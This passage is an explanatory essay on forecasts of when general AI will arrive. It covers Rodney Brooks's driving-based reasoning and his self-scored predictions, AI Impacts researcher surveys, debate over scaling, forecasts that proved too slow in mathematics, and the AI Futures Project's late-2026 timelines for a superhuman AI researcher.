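If *D* is 2049 at the earliest, then *G* is too. Brooks also thought that driving was "a very low bound", so *G* would come much later. In a book of interviews by Martin Ford, 18 experts' dates averaged 2099, and Brooks called even that wildly optimistic. He was one of the 18, and on these figures his own answer of 2200 raised the average by about six years.

The inequality holds if general intelligence includes the ability to drive. The definitions of Morris and colleagues and of Hendrycks and colleagues don't require physical skills, so under those, *G* could come before *D*. Even under a definition that includes driving, the conclusion depends on which forecast one trusts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level machines by 2029, and anyone who believed him could use the same inequality to conclude that cars would drive themselves by then. Brooks had good reason to start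 from driving, because Urmson had worked on it for over a decade and had a strong commercial incentive to be hopeful.

But Urmson may have been forecasting how long self-driving cars would take to spread, whereas the inequality depends on the year in which machines gain the ability. A reader pointed out that in another interview that spring, Urmson had predicted small deployments within five years, which would then "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". Working technologies can take decades to spread. Practical light bulbs date from 1879, but half of American homes did not have electricity until the 1920s. Brooks replied that the reader was reading a story into Urmson's words, and that the early deployments would not be Level 5. Brooks was right about the deployments, but Urmson's sentence still reads more naturally as a forecast about spread.

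General models then improved much faster than self-driving cars did. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, two months before California banned Waymo from its freeways. This does not contradict the inequality, because nobody has a Level 5 car and no system meets all the definitions of general intelligence. But it is evidence against using progress in driving to judge how fast the rest of AI is improving. Someone who did that in 2019 would have expected machines to handle traffic cones long before they could prove hard theorems.

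### Brooks's record

Brooks has scored his own predictions every January since 2019, which few forecasters do. He predicted that the "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work that researchers had already published. Large language models fitted this prediction well, as the paper behind them had appeared in 2017, but Brooks admits he had no idea it would be language models. He was too optimistic about home robots, delivery robots, electric car sales and chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

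He has also been too pessimistic. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest, might be "just around the corner", as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports. General models have since improved faster than before. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment, but Tesla launched it in Austin the same year.

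Many of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction stays correct as long as nothing happens, so a long list of them will usually look good in a field where people promise too much. They are still informative, because the executives who disagreed with him were wrong about nearly every one. He thinks this is because research ideas, publicity and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds, and people judge the timing of one from another. By that standard, the 2019 essay made the same mistake when it used Urmson's forecast about deployment to estimate when something would be invented.

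### What AI researchers have expected

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing which forecaster to quote. In the earliest known one, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They were right, as it had not been achieved by 2022.

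Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers who publish at leading conferences nearly the same questions in each survey. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought there was a 50% chance of reaching that point. Two surveys by other teams, in 2012 and 2019, used different definitions.

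| Survey | Respondents | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | Four groups, including conference participants and much-cited researchers | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | About 700 authors from the same two conferences | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | 2042 |

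The first row comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which the researchers posted online long after the survey, and the 2019 row comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The 2019 team also resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016. Their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change could be due to chance. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates for the four AI Impacts rounds, including the newest, published in September 2026.

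Between 2016 and 2022, the date that surveyed experts forecast for human-level AI moved by only two years. Over the same period, face recognition reached the level of forensic examiners, neural networks took over translation, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. The respondents had probably expected most of this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 they expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 and to drive trucks by 2027. The translation date turned out to be about right, and progress they had already expected gave them no reason to revise their forecast for human-level AI.

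The next twelve-year shift came in the fourteen months between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, during which ChatGPT was released. In 2016 the same researchers had expected a machine to write good high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could do it in late 2022, along with many other tasks that nobody had built it to do separately. This is the most likely reason for the shift, though AI Impacts notes that the 2023 survey also drew on more venues, so a different mix of people may account for some of it. The pattern suggests that an early and unexpectedly broad system changed researchers' expectations about general intelligence more than good narrow systems had.

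The dates themselves deserve little trust. In the latest round, the researchers also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the 50% dates for tasks and occupations are 56 years apart, and the researchers can't fully explain the gap. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies because those companies now publish less.

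### Would scaling be enough?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't show how respondents expect it to be achieved. Early in 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

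Opinion was more divided in an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. In the same survey, 22.3% thought that AGI already exists. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the difference between their results is only weak evidence that opinion has moved.

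The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and the models have improved much faster. Someone who doubted scaling in early 2025 may have meant that larger versions of the older models would not suffice, which could still be true. Others may have counted the new training as a current approach. The three quarters' answer can't be scored as right or wrong until people agree on what the question meant.

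### When forecasts were too slow

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who has written at length on when AGI might arrive, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd himself had expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. They reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. People with outstanding records in predicting world events did worse than AI experts, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

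The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He is scoring his own forecasts, but the survey's 28-year miss doesn't depend on his scoring.

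Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts made in 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030. The median expert also expected driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips to grow from 0.27% in late 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030, roughly doubling every year for six years. AI has since substantially helped to solve a very hard mathematical problem, but the driving forecast is still open.

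Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions. They expected self-driving cars too soon, and these have to work on every street before anyone can rely on them. Recently they have expected progress too late on problems whose answers a program can check. Todd notes that most people, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on jobs or economic growth by now. Those effects also depend on deployment.

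### The forecasts of late 2026

The shortest current forecasts come from groups that use a different kind of evidence. The AI Futures Project, a small research organisation that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", focuses on when AI could replace AI researchers. Its milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best ones work without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026) forecast that AI would probably reach this point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

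The forecast depends on a feedback loop. If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the research further. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes one of the group's methods, which takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts 1, and estimates how fast the remainder doubles. In an invented example, programmers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, and the remainder of 0.5 doubles every six months. The factor is then 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 9 after two years. If the doubling takes nine months instead, the factor after two years is only about 4. A small error in the measured rate can therefore shift the forecast by a year or more.

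The November update relied most on a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They said they would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate, and that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access.

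The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in a year. In January 2026 it had just moved its date for AI that codes autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In April it moved the median estimate of its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Honest forecasters revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but these revisions also show how much the forecasts depend on the latest measurement. The group's record on details is fairly good. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%.

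The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that some people are overreacting.

None of the AI Futures Project's methods uses results from face recognition, translation or driving, so the group had no reason to change its forecasts when California banned Waymo from its freeways the day after the November update. Critics can still object that the group, like the optimists of 1954, reasons from success at one kind of work. The group would answer that AI research, unlike translation, produces better AI. That difference weakens the objection but leaves open how quickly a machine that is excellent at research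 would become good at everything else. Such a machine might design a much better driving system within weeks, but engineers would still have to test it on real roads, where showing a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles.
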